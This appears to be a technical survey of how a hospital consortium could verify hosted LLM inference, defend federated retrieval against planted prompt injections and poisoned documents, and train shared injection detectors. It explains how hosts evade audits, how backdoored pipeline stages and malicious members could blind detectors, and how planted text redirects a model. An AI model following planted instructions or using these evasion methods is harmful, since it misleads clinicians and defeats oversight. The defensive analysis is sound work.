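If the host cheats on 1% of requests, three out of four alarms are false, so the clinic should count alarms over many answers rather than accuse a host over one. In 1,000 requests, an honest host would cause 30 alarms, give or take about 5. A host that cheats on 10% of requests would cause about 123, which is easy to recognise, but one that cheats on 1% would cause about 39, which could be chance. Over 100,000 requests, the host that cheats on 1% would cause 3,926 alarms instead of 3,000, far outside the normal variation of about 54. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the 3% false alarm rate holds for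 the clinic's own notes.

### Tests that need only the text

A user without the model's weights can compare a host's answers with those of a service the user trusts. Gao and colleagues' test checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. According to Zhou and colleagues, the test used about ten answers per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of distortion.

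*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from the host with many from a trusted copy, typically 100. When the answers are ranked by probability, the host's answer is equally likely to take any place if both come from the same model. This test was the most sensitive of three at finding hidden instructions meant to disable a model's refusals. None of the three could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models, but the new test did better on most of the others.

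Newer tests need less text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distributions of one-token answers and limits an audit to a few hundred output tokens. Its threat model includes a host that recognises published test prompts and sends them to the real model, and another that tries to imitate the real model's answers.

Hosts can also defeat simpler statistical tests. Karvonen and colleagues examined one based on how probable a host's tokens are on average. When they adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model so that its average matched the original model's, the test did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a host that goes further and fine-tunes a weak model to pass audits such as Gao and colleagues'.

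### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets a user check an answer without holding the weights or repeating the work. Random challenges make this possible, as a simple check on matrix multiplication shows. Suppose a host claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&5\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 3). Multiplying it by the second matrix gives (2, 7), and multiplying that by the first gives (16, 34). Multiplying the claimed product by (1, 3) gives (19, 34) instead, so the claimed product is wrong. Its 5 should be a 4. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. In a full proof system, the host also publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights in advance.

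Such proofs work on whole numbers, so the designers first replace the model's rounded arithmetic with an exact integer version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) did this for Qwen2.5-32B and proved a 4,096-token request in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops.

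Solberg's integer model is less accurate than the original. Its most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The proof for that request is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof also leaks some information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them. Revealing the weights is harmless for a public model, but the hospitals' adapters may have memorised patient notes.

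Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion per token, with proofs of about 19 MB. By default, a proof covers only one token, and FlashProve does not check random sampling. If the host cuts an answer short, it still passes as a shorter answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

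Both systems require the host to serve the integer model, because an ordinary copy would sometimes give different answers. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this requirement by checking random parts of the original computation, allowing for rounding. At its default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The design is meant for large commercial models, but a measured proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

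A user could also wait until the host has sent its answers, then ask for proofs of only a few. At Solberg's price, proving 100,000 requests would cost $6,400, while proving a random 1% would cost $64. Like the spot checks on training, this is likely to catch frequent cheating but likely to miss a single altered answer.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | Who needs the weights | Cost | What it can miss |
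|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Host and checker | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and one pass to recheck | Text written by a smaller model, slight fine-tuning |
| Token-DiFR | Host and checker | One pass to recheck | Small changes in short samples |
| Tests on text | Host and a trusted reference service | Up to 100 reference answers per prompt | 8-bit compression, hosts that recognise or imitate the test |
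| Two hosts and a referee | Both hosts | More than twice the computation | Hosts that collude |
| Sable | Host | 41 to 50 times the computation | Errors the integer model itself introduces |
| Enclave attestation | Host's enclave | Under 7% for most requests on recent Nvidia processors, according to Zhou and colleagues | Owners who break the hardware |

The clinic's best option is Token-DiFR, with one of the hospitals as the checker. The hospitals already have the weights, and rechecking a few dozen answers a week would take little computing time. The checker sees the prompts, so the clinic should send made-up notes that the host cannot tell from real ones.

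### One dishonest stage in a chain

When four volunteers each run eight layers, the clinic has to trust all of them. If one volunteer in 20 is dishonest, a random chain of four has a 19% chance of including at least one dishonest volunteer, and a chain of 20 has a 64% chance. A dishonest volunteer could run their layers at 4 bits, skip some of them or load altered weights.

Ersoy and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls just one middle stage during training can plant a backdoor. During serving, a volunteer could load a backdoored stage without having to introduce the changes gradually.

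Fingerprints can help in a system like Petals because the clinic's own computer receives the last layer's activations and can record them without relying on any volunteer. A hospital with the full weights can then recheck the answer. A mismatch would show that something went wrong but not which volunteer caused it. To find out, the clinic could have each volunteer sign and return a copy of its output activations. The hospital could then rerun each stage to find which output does not follow from its input.

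This procedure is untested, and an attacker could exploit a weakness in it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers hosts that change a model's answer while barely changing the last layer's activations, so that a fingerprint taken there looks normal. A backdoored stage may also behave almost normally on every prompt without the trigger, and Ong and colleagues expected such slight changes to be hard to detect.

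Ong and colleagues split models across two graphics cards, but no attacker controlled either card. Karvonen and colleagues also tested models served by a single operator, as did Solberg. Dolatabadi and colleagues put attackers inside a pipeline, but during training, when verifiers could compare each message with thousands of earlier ones from the same stage. A clinic that sends a few prompts through a new chain of volunteers has no earlier messages to use for that comparison.

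## Prompt injection between organisations and jointly trained detectors

Even when volunteers run every layer of the right model correctly, the model can return a harmful answer if an attacker has written part of the text it reads. In prompt injection, the attacker's text contains instructions that the model follows instead of its user's. Organisations expose each other to this risk when one model reads documents from all of them. In tests on ordinary document stores, a single planted passage was often enough to change an answer.

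Organisations can also train a shared detector of such attacks without pooling their users' prompts. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of one small study of prompt injection and a larger one of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Both studies simulated the participating organisations, and neither included a malicious one.

### One question across 20 document stores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document store for passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. In federated RAG, each organisation keeps its own store. Stripelis, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval*, describe such a system. If the 20 hospitals used it, a doctor's question about blood thinners and kidney failure would pass through four steps:

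1. A server sends the question to every hospital.
2. Each hospital searches its own store and returns the closest documents with their scores.
3. The server merges the lists and puts the highest-ranked documents into the prompt.
4. The model reads the documents and the question, and writes an answer.

In *C-FedRAG* (Addison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the server merges the organisations' documents inside a secure enclave, and in the most protected mode the model also runs in one. In tests with four medical collections, this mode answered 78% of medical exam questions correctly, taking about 25 seconds per question. The design protects against a curious or compromised server but does not address a hospital that plants text in its documents.

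The question leaks in the first step, because every hospital has to read it to search. If a doctor asks about a rare drug reaction, 19 other hospitals learn that someone has such a patient. Sending an embedding instead of text would help little, since attackers can often turn embeddings back into text. The doctor's hospital could search its own store first and ask the others only if it finds nothing.

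A malicious hospital can plant false documents or instructions in the second step, and it largely controls how high they rank. The server scores each document as $1/(60 + i + 1)$, where $i$ is its position in a list. If that list is the hospital's own and positions start at zero, every hospital's first document scores 1/61, however poor the match. With four hospitals and room for eight documents, each hospital would fill two places in every prompt. If the server instead ranks documents by the scores that hospitals report, a malicious hospital can report a perfect match for its own documents.

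Access rights may not be enforced in the third step. A hospital may let only its psychiatric staff read certain notes, but once a note is in the merged prompt, the model can repeat it to whoever asked the question. Stripelis and colleagues check which organisations may take part, but do not describe checking which documents each user may read. Hospitals could check this before they search, but they would then learn who asked the question as well as what was asked.

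Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that citations, scores and repeated answers may also reveal whether a store contains a particular document or topic.

### How little planted text is enough

A planted document can change a model's answer even when the store is large, because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker added five texts per target question to a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The model gave the attacker's answer to between 95% and 100% of the target questions from two datasets.

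Planted instructions can affect the answers to many questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a test in which a single document told models to answer "Yes" to everything. The attack worked on most of the 11 models and 11 datasets, often succeeding nearly every time. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

Defences vary widely in effectiveness. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) uses an automated judge to count how many of 100 answers supported the attacker's claim. The table shows the results without a defence and with two of the three defences tested, labelled "Prompt" and "Trust".

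| Question set | Planted passages | No defence | "Prompt" | "Trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 35 | 61 | 11 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 77 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 42 | 55 | 7 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 59 | 65 | 2 |

The judge was unsure about another 6 to 29 answers in each group. Even so, the "Prompt" defence made results worse in three of the four settings.

These experiments used one database. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested one or two databases, with one or both poisoned, which is closer to the hospitals' situation. They spread each false claim over five documents of about 120 words, with roughly 24 words in each supporting the claim. One document might state it briefly while another treated it as background. Across 108 configurations, the attack grew stronger when the model read more documents and when both databases were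 poisoned, while a clean second database could weaken it.

However, the second database was a copy of the first, so it always held a clean version of any poisoned topic. Real hospitals hold different records, and sometimes only the malicious hospital will have anything on a topic.

### Scoring partners and filtering documents

A system can learn which partners are reliable from the answers they help to produce. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, gave each source a reliability score that rises after correct answers and falls after wrong ones. They tested six sources whose content they had corrupted to different degrees, from none of it to all of it.

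When all six sources covered the same documents, scoring raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 37.4% to 46.6%, close to the 49.0% it reached with clean sources. When each source held different documents, as hospitals do, accuracy rose only from 34.4% to 37.4%. The most reliable source often lacked the relevant document, so favouring it brought in irrelevant ones.

The corruption was random noise, so these results are weak evidence of how the system would handle a deliberate attacker. A malicious hospital could supply good documents until it had a high score and then plant a false one. Scores also depend on users' feedback. The blockchain checks that feedback belongs to a real query, but not that it is honest.

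Other defences examine the retrieved documents, but they use different criteria for what is suspicious. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for groups of documents that resemble coordinated attacks. It may miss an attack that places only a few documents in the results, and it may remove legitimate documents that agree with each other, such as notes from hospitals that follow the same guideline. *RAGSentinel* (2026) instead removes outliers. Its guarantee requires most of the documents to be legitimate, which can fail if one malicious hospital out of 20 supplies most of the documents on a topic.

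The hospitals can limit each partner to one document per prompt and show the doctor where each document came from. They should also prevent the model from sending messages or changing records in response to a retrieved document. A single false document can still mislead the model, but these measures limit the damage and make the document's source easier to trace.

Most work on federated retrieval has tried to hide documents and queries instead of testing systems against dishonest partners. *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a review that lists limited evaluation among the field's main open problems.

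*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a perspective paper about allied armed forces that train a model together. It reports no attack experiments but describes four threats: extracting secrets, free-riding, disrupting the model and spreading false information. The last involves corrupting training data and weights, which is poisoning rather than prompt injection in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues propose simulated attacks under expert supervision and jointly written security policies as defences, but do not test them.

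### How a shared detector works

A detector reads a prompt or document and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. A hospital that trains a detector alone learns only from attacks it has noticed. In federated training, several hospitals improve one detector together, each using its own prompts, which it has labelled harmless or malicious.

The detector can be very small. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, used a fixed public model to turn each prompt into an embedding and trained only a logistic regression on the embeddings. With embeddings of 384 numbers, an update contains 385 values, or about 1.5 KB.

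Even a small update can reveal a prompt, because the gradient from one prompt is its embedding multiplied by a number, as with the single neurons in Shi and colleagues' attack. Training on many prompts mixes their embeddings, but Jayathilaka added neither secure aggregation nor noise.

### What the two experiments found

Of the two papers, only Jayathilaka's deals specifically with prompt injection. Jayathilaka split 407 training prompts among three clients, with different proportions of attack prompts, and ran ten rounds of FedAvg. The federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, but so did one trained on the pooled data.

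Averaging did no visible harm on this easy task, but Jayathilaka did not test detectors trained by one client alone, so the result does not show what members gain. The test set was also small. With no misses in 51 attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and so could the false alarm rate. The paper also describes one client's data inconsistently, as either half or nine-tenths malicious.

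In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents that exchange messages and use tools. Their detector, FGLGuard, examines who sent what to whom and looks for unsafe behaviour, including behaviour caused by injected instructions. Four simulated organisations each held part of the training data. On the largest dataset, each had 400 recorded tasks.

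The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Test set | Trained alone | Trained on pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.726 |
| R-Judge | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.895 |
| AgentDojo | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.680 |

Members gained between 0.06 and 0.13 compared with training alone. The advantage over pooled data is harder to interpret because the pooled detector was an earlier design, which may explain some of the difference. Scores were lowest on AgentDojo, the test built around prompt injection.

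In a live test on AgentDojo, the federated detector reduced the attacks' success rate from 40.1% to 23.0%. With detectors trained alone, the rate averaged 31.7% but ranged from 15.9% to 39.8%. The agents also completed 65.0% of their ordinary tasks with the federated detector, compared with 57.5% with no detector.

Real traffic usually contains far fewer attacks than these datasets, in which 38% to 53% of cases were unsafe. When Yu and colleagues reduced the unsafe share to 5% and gave members very different data, the detector caught 22% of unsafe cases at a false alarm rate of up to 10%. In 1,000 cases, it would catch 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and raise up to 95 false alarms.

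### Members with different traffic

A detector trained on one organisation's traffic may be useless at another. Clinical notes are full of commands such as "disregard previous dose", which a bank's detector might flag as an attack. Yu and colleagues found that detectors trained on one type of data scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on average when tested on the others, which is barely better than guessing.

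When members with four types of data trained a detector together, it scored within 0.03 of one trained on their pooled data. But it scored 0.589 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.680 when every member had AgentDojo data, though the detector trained on four types of data also had fewer AgentDojo examples to learn from. A hospital would probably gain more from training a detector with other hospitals than with a bank and a software company.

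Weighting members in the average by the amount of data they held reduced the AgentDojo score to 0.519, so Yu and colleagues gave each type of data equal weight.

### Teaching the detector to ignore an attack

A malicious member can label its own attacks as harmless. Suppose these attacks all contain an unusual phrase, and the detector has one weight for that phrase. If the 19 honest members leave the weight at zero and the malicious member sends −100, the average is −5. An attack that would have scored 3, which converts to a 95% probability of being malicious, now scores −2, which converts to 12%.

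Limits on outlying updates would stop such a crude change. But if the attacker lowers the weight by 10 in each round, the average reaches −5 after ten rounds unless an honest member has examples that push it back. Real embeddings spread a phrase over many numbers, which gives the attacker less freedom. The hospitals could also use the screening methods for fine-tuning updates here, but with the same weaknesses and conflict with secure aggregation.

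FGLGuard's other rules create two further openings, which Yu and colleagues did not test:

- *Equal weight for each type of data.* If one of 20 hospitals could declare its data to be a separate type, its share of the average would rise from 5% to 50%.
- *The shared threshold.* Members report the detector's scores on their own labelled cases, and the server picks a threshold that flags at most 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose 19 honest hospitals each report 50 harmless cases. A malicious hospital that invents 106 more, all with scores near 1, would force the threshold above almost every real score, and the detector would hardly ever raise an alarm.

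The coordinator can prevent both by assigning the types itself and limiting how many cases each member reports.

A shared detector also lets attackers test their attacks in private. Every member has a copy, so a malicious member, or an intruder at any hospital, can rewrite an attack until it passes, and the same text would then pass at all 20 hospitals. If each hospital also kept a second detector that it trained alone and never shared, the attacker could not test against all of them.

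### Sharing samples or fingerprints instead

Hospitals could simply send each other the attacks they find. A person can read each sample before using it, and everyone knows who sent it. A malicious member could cause false alarms by submitting harmless text as an attack, but it could not easily make the others ignore a real attack. The main difficulty is that sharing samples could expose private text, because an attack may be embedded in a patient's note and filters sometimes flag private text that contains no attack.

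Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose sharing fingerprints of suspicious prompts. They designed the method for services within one company, such as Microsoft, that may not exchange users' prompts. The service that spots an attack does the following:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders.
2. It turns the text into an embedding, for example of 768 numbers.
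3. It keeps only each number's sign, as one bit.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability $1/(e^{\alpha}+1)$. At $\alpha = 2$, this changes about 92 of the 768 bits.

Other services fingerprint their own prompts and look for any that differ from the shared fingerprint in only a few bits. At $\alpha = 2$, the method recognised paraphrased attacks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. Among 100,000 entries, it ranked the correct match first 79.2% of the time, while unprotected embeddings did so 85.3% of the time.

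The privacy guarantee of $\alpha = 2$ applies to each bit separately, so it is much weaker for a whole fingerprint. For two prompts whose fingerprints differ in all 768 bits, the whole fingerprint has an epsilon of 1,536, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. Gill and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct prompts from fingerprints. The hospitals should therefore treat fingerprints of patient text as confidential.

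Fingerprints find variants of known attacks, whereas a trained detector might also recognise new ones. Because attack text is usually less sensitive than ordinary prompts, the hospitals can get some of both benefits without federated training by sharing cleaned attack samples. Each hospital can then train its own detector on those samples and its own harmless prompts. Neither Jayathilaka nor Yu and colleagues compared a federated detector with this simpler arrangement. They also did not measure how well their detectors resist an attacker who has a copy to practise on, or how much accuracy the detectors lose under secure aggregation or differential privacy.

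## Combining the protections and testing the result

Protections that work alone can undermine one another when the hospitals combine them. The main conflict is between secure aggregation and screening. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that robust rules require the individual updates, which secure aggregation normally hides.

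The hospitals can resolve this conflict with little downside by screening updates inside a secure enclave, if they trust the hardware and the people with physical access to it. Other problems have no comparably easy solution. Tests cannot show that the finished model is free of backdoors, and removing one hospital's contribution usually requires retraining the model.

### Screening inside an enclave

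An enclave can decrypt the updates, screen them with any method and release only the average. Safe-FedLLM's probe uses 81,920 numbers from each update, so an ordinary processor could check the updates from all 20 hospitals in well under a second.

Screening that runs the language model itself needs a graphics card in confidential mode, and measurements of the slowdown differ. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* a 1% to 3% loss in inference speed on Nvidia's B200, but a 30% to 40% loss with standard software settings. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. A consortium that tests 20 adapters per round could accept even the highest of these losses.

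*CrowdGuard* (2022) places the enclaves at the clients instead. Each client's enclave receives the other clients' models, examines how their layers respond to the client's own data, and votes on which models look suspicious. The screening can therefore use real test data, which the coordinator lacks. However, each hospital would have physical access to an enclave that holds the other hospitals' updates, and the interposer attacks require such access.

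### Screening on secret shares

Hospitals that distrust the hardware can instead split each update into two random shares and send one to each of two servers run by different organisations. The servers then screen the updates under multi-party computation. Multiplying two hidden numbers is the slow part, because the servers have to exchange messages each time. Krum and FLAME compare every pair of updates, and each comparison takes one multiplication per parameter.

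Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, reduced this work by comparing short summaries. Both servers generate the same random list of plus and minus signs, apply the signs to the numbers in their shares, and add up the results. Suppose an update is (5, 2, 4), its shares are (3, 9, 1) and (2, −7, 3), and the signs are plus, minus, plus. Without communicating, one server gets 3 − 9 + 1 = −5 and the other gets 2 + 7 + 3 = 12. These add up to 7, the same as 5 − 2 + 4. For 20 clients, about 2,000 such sums per update are enough to estimate the squared distances between updates to within about 10%. After screening, the servers add up the accepted updates in full.

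With 32 clients and an image model of 11 million parameters, one round of FLAME under the older method took more than four hours and sent about 17,000 GB between the servers. With summaries, it took 133 seconds and sent less than 4 GB. The hospitals' setup has fewer clients and fewer parameters, so they could expect a round to take less than two minutes. But the two servers must follow the protocol and not collude. Private screening also has the weaknesses of the rule it runs, and FLAME did little to stop harmful updates to language models.

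Safe-FedLLM's probe might suit this arrangement better. It multiplies an update by fixed, known numbers and adds up the results, which each server can do alone. Only scaling the update to length 1 needs private multiplications, about 82,000 per hospital. Tao and colleagues did not test the probe in this arrangement. *FedLNS* (2026) also screens a compact part of each update, and it needs no labelled attacks. However, its signatures come from the normalisation layers, which the hospitals' LoRA setup leaves frozen.

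Testing each update's behaviour under multi-party computation is slow. *SLVR* (2025) tests each client's model on other clients' validation data without revealing the model or the data. Doing this for a language model requires private inference. The Puma scheme takes about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so producing one token from each of 20 updated models would take about 100 minutes.

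### Proving that an update is small

A hospital can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update meets a condition without revealing anything else about the update. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), each client proves that the length of its update is below a limit. The server drops clients whose proofs fail and still obtains the sum of the remaining updates, in three rounds of messages.

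For an update of about 16,000 numbers, generating the proofs took 15 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4 processor. The time grows roughly in proportion to the update's size, so generating proofs for the hospitals' 6.8 million numbers would take about 1.7 hours. Each upload would grow from 13.6 MB to about 218 MB. These are rough estimates, because Ma and colleagues chose their security settings for small models and consider language models out of scope.

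A limit on length stops only crude attacks. In the earlier example with five hospitals, the honest updates had lengths between 3.6 and 6.1. The crude malicious update, (40, −40), has a length of 57 and would fail. The subtle one, (4, 2), has a length of 4.5 and would pass any limit that accepts all the honest updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit to the direction and length of each update separately, but its validity proofs also concern size.

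*VeriLoRA* (2025) goes much further and proves that a client carried out every step of LoRA fine-tuning correctly, on models with billions of parameters. This would catch a free-rider who sends random numbers, but not a hospital that trains correctly on harmful text, because the proof hides the text and does not check its content.

### Summing in small groups

The coordinator can also divide the hospitals into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule such as the median to the group sums. Larger groups protect privacy better, but they leave fewer uncorrupted sums because one malicious hospital corrupts its group's sum. The table assumes three malicious hospitals and randomly assigned groups.

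| Hospitals per group | Groups | Tokens behind each sum | Chance that at least half the sums are spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4,096 | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 8,192 | 56% |
| 5 | 4 | 10,240 | 96% |
| 10 | 2 | 20,480 | 100% |

Only groups of two hospitals are safe against sabotage here, but the sum of two updates hides very little. A hospital has no protection if its partner colludes with the coordinator, because they can subtract the partner's update from the sum.

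*FedGT* (2023) uses overlapping groups to work out which clients are malicious. The overlaps reduce privacy further because the coordinator can subtract one group's summed updates from another's. If one group contains hospitals A, B, C and D and another contains A, B and C, the difference is D's update. FedGT therefore provides the same privacy as secure aggregation over the smallest set of clients that the coordinator can isolate by combining group sums.

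### What noise does to screening

Differential privacy protects records and limits each participant's influence, but its noise makes honest and malicious updates harder to tell apart, as *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out.

Nayak (2024) simulated this in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, using 20 clients and a small synthetic dataset. Five of the clients reversed and doubled their updates. The F1 scores are for the rarer of two categories.

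| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 0.722 |
| Plain average | 0.030 |
| Noise only | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean only | 0.393 |
| Noise and trimmed mean | 0.119 |

Noise removed most of the trimmed mean's benefit. The combined method was right 65% of the time, worse than always guessing the more common category. It also gave almost no privacy. Nayak's formula puts epsilon at about 9, but it assumes that each client joins one round in 20, and here every client joined every round. The accounting method used earlier for the hospitals gives an epsilon of more than 900.

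Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that privacy noise can hide malicious updates from six defences when training image and text classifiers. Attackers who exploited this succeeded about 90% of the time. Noise that stopped backdoors in earlier tests may therefore fail against attackers who plan for it.

Noise added after a robust rule has run does not interfere with the rule's screening of updates. *Giskard* (2026), for example, computes a median under multi-party computation, which hides the inputs from the other parties without noise. However, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that the output of robust rules can depend strongly on one client, which increases the noise required. Replacing one hospital's clipped update moves the average of 20 updates by at most a tenth of the clipping norm. The same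 replacement can make Krum choose a different update up to two clipping norms away, so Krum could need 20 times as much noise.

A similar problem affects patients if the enclave screens updates that contain no added noise, because one patient's notes could push a hospital's score over the threshold and remove its entire update from the average. If each hospital adds enough noise before sending its update, nothing the enclave does afterwards can weaken the patient's privacy guarantee.

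### Testing a model that no one holds

Splitting the weights creates a different conflict, because each contributor to a pipeline run holds one stage and cannot measure how the whole model answers. Testing the whole model requires every stage's owner to take part, and a dishonest owner who recognises the test can load clean weights until it ends.

Unextractable Protocol Models make auditing even harder because they keep changing the weights so that stages copied at different times do not work together. An auditor must know the changes made in between to compare a stage with an older copy, and a rollback works only if all the stages saved checkpoints at about the same time. To test the model independently, one party has to hold every stage, which also lets that party copy the model.

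### A design for the 20 hospitals

The hospitals' base model is public and the members know each other, so they have no reason to split the weights. A reasonable design would be:

1. Each hospital downloads the base model from Meta, checks its hash, and accepts only $A$ and $B$ matrices of the agreed shapes. The hospitals also compare hashes of the adapters they receive, so that the coordinator cannot send one of them a special version.
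2. In each round, a hospital takes one training step on notes from 800 patients instead of on 8 notes. It uses each patient in only one round, clips each patient's gradient, and adds noise with a multiplier of 1 before anything leaves the building. This gives each patient an epsilon of about 5.3 however many rounds there are. NVIDIA's FLARE software can enforce this rule at each site.
3. The hospitals send their noisy updates to an attested enclave in a guarded data centre that none of them runs. The enclave gives every hospital the same starting weight, reduces that weight if the probe finds the update suspicious, and releases only the average.
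4. After the last round, the coordinator trains the adapter on examples of safe and helpful answers, then checks that its discharge summaries have not become less accurate.
5. Each hospital runs its own copy of the finished model, so prompts stay on site.

If each hospital adds its own noise, the noise in the average has a norm about 0.73 times the clipping norm, compared with 0.16 times if the enclave added it once. But anyone who breaks into the enclave then gets only noisy updates. Pairwise masks would protect the updates better against such a break-in, but the probe would not work on masked updates.

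One hundred rounds would need 80,000 patients per hospital. Smaller hospitals could plan for 20 rounds and 16,000 patients. The consortium would also have to train the probe on updates with the same amount of noise.

Several risks remain:

- The noise may spoil the model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, training language models stayed stable only up to a noise multiplier of 0.0001, and quality still fell clearly. Relative to the clipping norm, the noise on each hospital's update would be about 12 times as large. The setups differ, so the hospitals need to test this first.
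- An intruder who knows the probe may get past it. With three hospitals, the intruder would control 15% of every average.
- If all the hospitals buy example notes from one poisoned source, no hospital's update will stand out.
- A technician at the data centre could attack the enclave's hardware.
- An epsilon of 5.3 still allows one patient's notes to make some results 200 times as likely.
- A hospital that leaves can keep its copy of the adapter.

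### SecureLLM's three layers

*SecureLLM* (Kalodanis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the system than most published proposals, with three layers of protection. The first encrypts updates in transit, with new keys for every round. In the second, several servers check each update's digital signature and test it for anomalies, then combine the updates under multi-party computation. The third adds noise to users' queries and the model's answers.

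The first layer serves the same purpose in the hospitals' design, but the other two layers differ. The design screens updates in an enclave instead of under multi-party computation, and it adds noise during training rather than to the answers, where noise could change a drug or a dose.

The hardest part of the combination is checking every update for anomalies without letting any server read it. SecureLLM requires this but does not specify the test or its overhead. It also encrypts updates with AES-GCM, a standard cipher whose encrypted values cannot simply be added together, so the servers would have to decrypt the updates within the joint computation or receive secret shares instead. Kalodanis and colleagues acknowledge that the layers could interact badly, for example if their delays and noise add up.

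Their experiment tests only noise during training. They fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a small model, on 1,000 text samples with and without differential privacy.

| Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 84.2 seconds | 124.5 seconds |
| Perplexity | 39.8 | 43.1 |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 66.3% | 60.8% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the noise removed about a third of the attacker's advantage over chance. The published samples show that the noise also made the text less grammatical. The experiment didn't include encrypted updates, updates combined from several parties, or malicious updates, so the results give no evidence that the protections work together.

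Another integrated proposal, *SafeLM*, does report the overhead of its parts. Encryption made a client's round 18.6 times as long, and the full system made it 19.7 times as long. The encryption test covered only 35 parameters, so the hospitals cannot infer from it how long encrypting 6.8 million would take.

### Measuring leakage with planted records

The hospitals can measure leakage by adding notes about invented patients to a trial training run. They write 1,000 such notes, choose 500 at random and add those to the training data. An auditor who does not know which 500 they chose then tries to identify them from the finished model, for instance by looking for unusually low losses. A second auditor can use published gradient inversion methods to attack the updates in the form the enclave receives.

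The definition of differential privacy limits how well any such attack can do. If it flags a share $\text{TPR}$ of the planted notes and a share $\text{FPR}$ of the notes left out, then

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Suppose the auditor flags 10% of the planted notes and 1% of the others. The ratio is 10, so, apart from sampling error, epsilon must be at least about 2.3, which is consistent with the promised 5.3. A ratio reliably above 200 would mean that the software is faulty, perhaps because it adds the noise before clipping. A low ratio is weaker evidence that the software is correct, because a stronger attack might produce a higher ratio.

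GovTech Singapore's guide also recommends comparing the private model with local and centralised versions. If the federated model's summaries are no better than those from a model that one hospital trained alone, the hospitals have no reason to accept the remaining risks.

### Attack rehearsals and release tests

Most of the defences in the published experiments faced attackers who knew nothing about them. The hospitals should instead give a test team control of three simulated hospitals, the probe's weights, the noise settings and the release tests. The team should try at least these attacks:

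- Behave honestly for many rounds before attacking.
- Coordinate the three updates so that each looks normal.
- Shape an update to score just below the probe's threshold.
- Make the model refuse legitimate requests as well as answer dangerous ones.

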